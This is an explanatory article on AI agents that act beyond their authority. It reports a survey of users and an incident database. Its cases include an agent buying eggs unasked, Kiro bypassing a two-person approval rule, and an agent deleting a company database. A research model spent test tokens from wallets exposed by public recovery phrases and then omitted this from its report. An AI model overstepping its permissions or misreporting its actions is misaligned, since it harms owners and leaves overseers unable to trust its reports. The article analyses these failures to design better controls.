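Reports of agents acting without asking outnumbered reports of needless questions by more than three to one. This ratio may not reflect how common each problem is. People are more likely to write about a deleted database than an unnecessary prompt, but they may never discover some of the actions an agent took without asking. The model that sorted the posts was usually right when it identified a failure, but it missed about a third of the failures.

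The researchers also showed written scenarios to 73 experienced users. Across the 23 categories, how often a failure appeared on Reddit was almost unrelated to how many participants had experienced it. Participants rated bypassing a security control as the most serious failure, at 4.2 out of 5, and needless questions among the least serious, at 1.9. They also expected the most serious failures to be among the hardest to notice. Only 14 to 17 people rated each category, so the individual scores are rough.

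These ratings support asking when an agent is unsure whether to take a consequential action. But participants judged a single needless question in a story, so the ratings don't measure the effect of dozens in a day.

Participants who had experienced a failure most often suggested changing the agent's instructions, which made up 36% of their longer-term remedies. For failures involving authority, people tended to suggest changing the agent's permissions. Yue's experience supports changing permissions, because her instruction was already clear.

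### Incidents with real accounts

Wang and colleagues examined 695 incidents involving chatbots and agents from two public databases. They sorted the incidents into 12 types of failure, some incidents falling under more than one. The most common type was "boundary violation", with 261 incidents in which a system did more than its user had asked or reached something the user did not know it could access. In one, a photo tool changed a student's apparent race when she asked for a more professional picture. In 91 of the 261 incidents, the system made and carried out decisions with little user involvement.

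In one case, Fowler, a Washington Post writer, asked OpenAI's Operator to find the cheapest dozen eggs available for delivery. The agent needed logins for grocery services to search, then used that access to place an order. According to Wang and colleagues, it spent about $31. The user saw searching and buying as different actions, but the same account allowed both.

Another 44 incidents involved authority that spread beyond its original purpose. For example, Amazon's coding agent Kiro inherited an engineer's elevated access when assigned to fix a bug. With that access, Kiro bypassed a rule requiring two people to approve changes to a live system and took a cloud service in mainland China offline for about 13 hours.

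A permission can also be broader than its holder realizes. A coding agent deleted the main database of a company called PocketOS, along with the backups on the same system, in about nine seconds. It used a credential that was issued for managing internet domains but also allowed deletion. A developer who looked only at the credential's stated purpose would not have classified it as dangerous.

Wang and colleagues list several ways approval steps fail. The agent may skip the step, the step may not cover the one action that matters, or the agent may inherit the authority of the person who was supposed to approve. Reviewers may also stop paying attention. Yue found that a stop command can fail too.

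These counts do not measure how common each failure is, because the databases overrepresent severe and newsworthy events. Some of the 695 incidents involved attackers. The researchers say that in many others the system misread an ordinary request, a failure that a test based on malicious instructions would not detect.

### The cryptocurrency wallet

An agent can also use authority that nobody gave it. *A rogue OpenAI agent robbed a crypto wallet to obtain funds* (Grigera Naón, 2026) describes an incident that OpenAI disclosed. On June 26, an internal research model was updating a cryptocurrency trading app and had to run its code on Sepolia, a test version of the Ethereum network. This required a fee in test tokens, which have little real-world value. The model had no funded wallet and no permission to spend tokens.

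After failing to get free tokens, the model checked 362 wallet addresses linked to already-public recovery phrases, which work much like passwords. It found a wallet with enough tokens and used it to pay the fees.

The agent's logs show that it considered whether it had permission and concluded that the spending was acceptable because the phrase was public and the tokens had no cash value. OpenAI's report warns that a model may decide for itself that an action is harmless and take it without the owner's permission. AuthorizationBench separates authorization from harm for the same reason, since an agent that checks only whether an action is harmful can misjudge whether it is allowed.

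The model left the spending out of its final report, and OpenAI discovered the spending three months later while auditing old runs. A user who relied on the agent's summary would have known that the task was finished but not that the agent had spent money. OpenAI has since blocked internet access in similar tests and expanded its monitoring to cover all model activity.

NVIDIA's two-part test also fails to cover this case, because spending from a stranger's wallet neither needed the user's delegated authority nor caused a physical change. To find the danger, a developer would have had to ask what the agent's code could reach through an open internet connection.

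### Classifying tools when no stranger is involved

These cases suggest adding a question to NVIDIA's test for every tool: what could the agent do with it after misreading or forgetting the request? The answer can justify a restriction even if all the data comes from the user:

| Task using only trusted data | Possible mistake | Control that would still work |
|---|---|---|
| Suggest which of the user's own notes to delete | Deletes them without waiting | Read-only access until the user approves a list |
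| Check the price of a standing grocery order | Places the order | An account or permission that cannot buy |
| Adjust the heating to the user's schedule | Turns it off in winter | A fixed temperature range |
| Test the user's code | Uses an account that nobody offered | No internet access, and only the credentials the task needs |

Taint tracing would not help with any of these tasks, because there is nothing to mark as untrusted. But PAuth would flag the grocery order if the user had asked only for a price, and a shop that required AP2 mandates would reject the order if the user had not signed one.

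Deleting one email is a small mistake, but a tool that can repeat the action hundreds of times in one run needs a limit. The software could let the agent move a few messages to the trash, then pause and show the user a list before it continues. This would interrupt the user far less often than asking about every message. The user also needs a stop button that shuts off the agent's tools directly, because a message telling the agent to stop works only if the model follows it.
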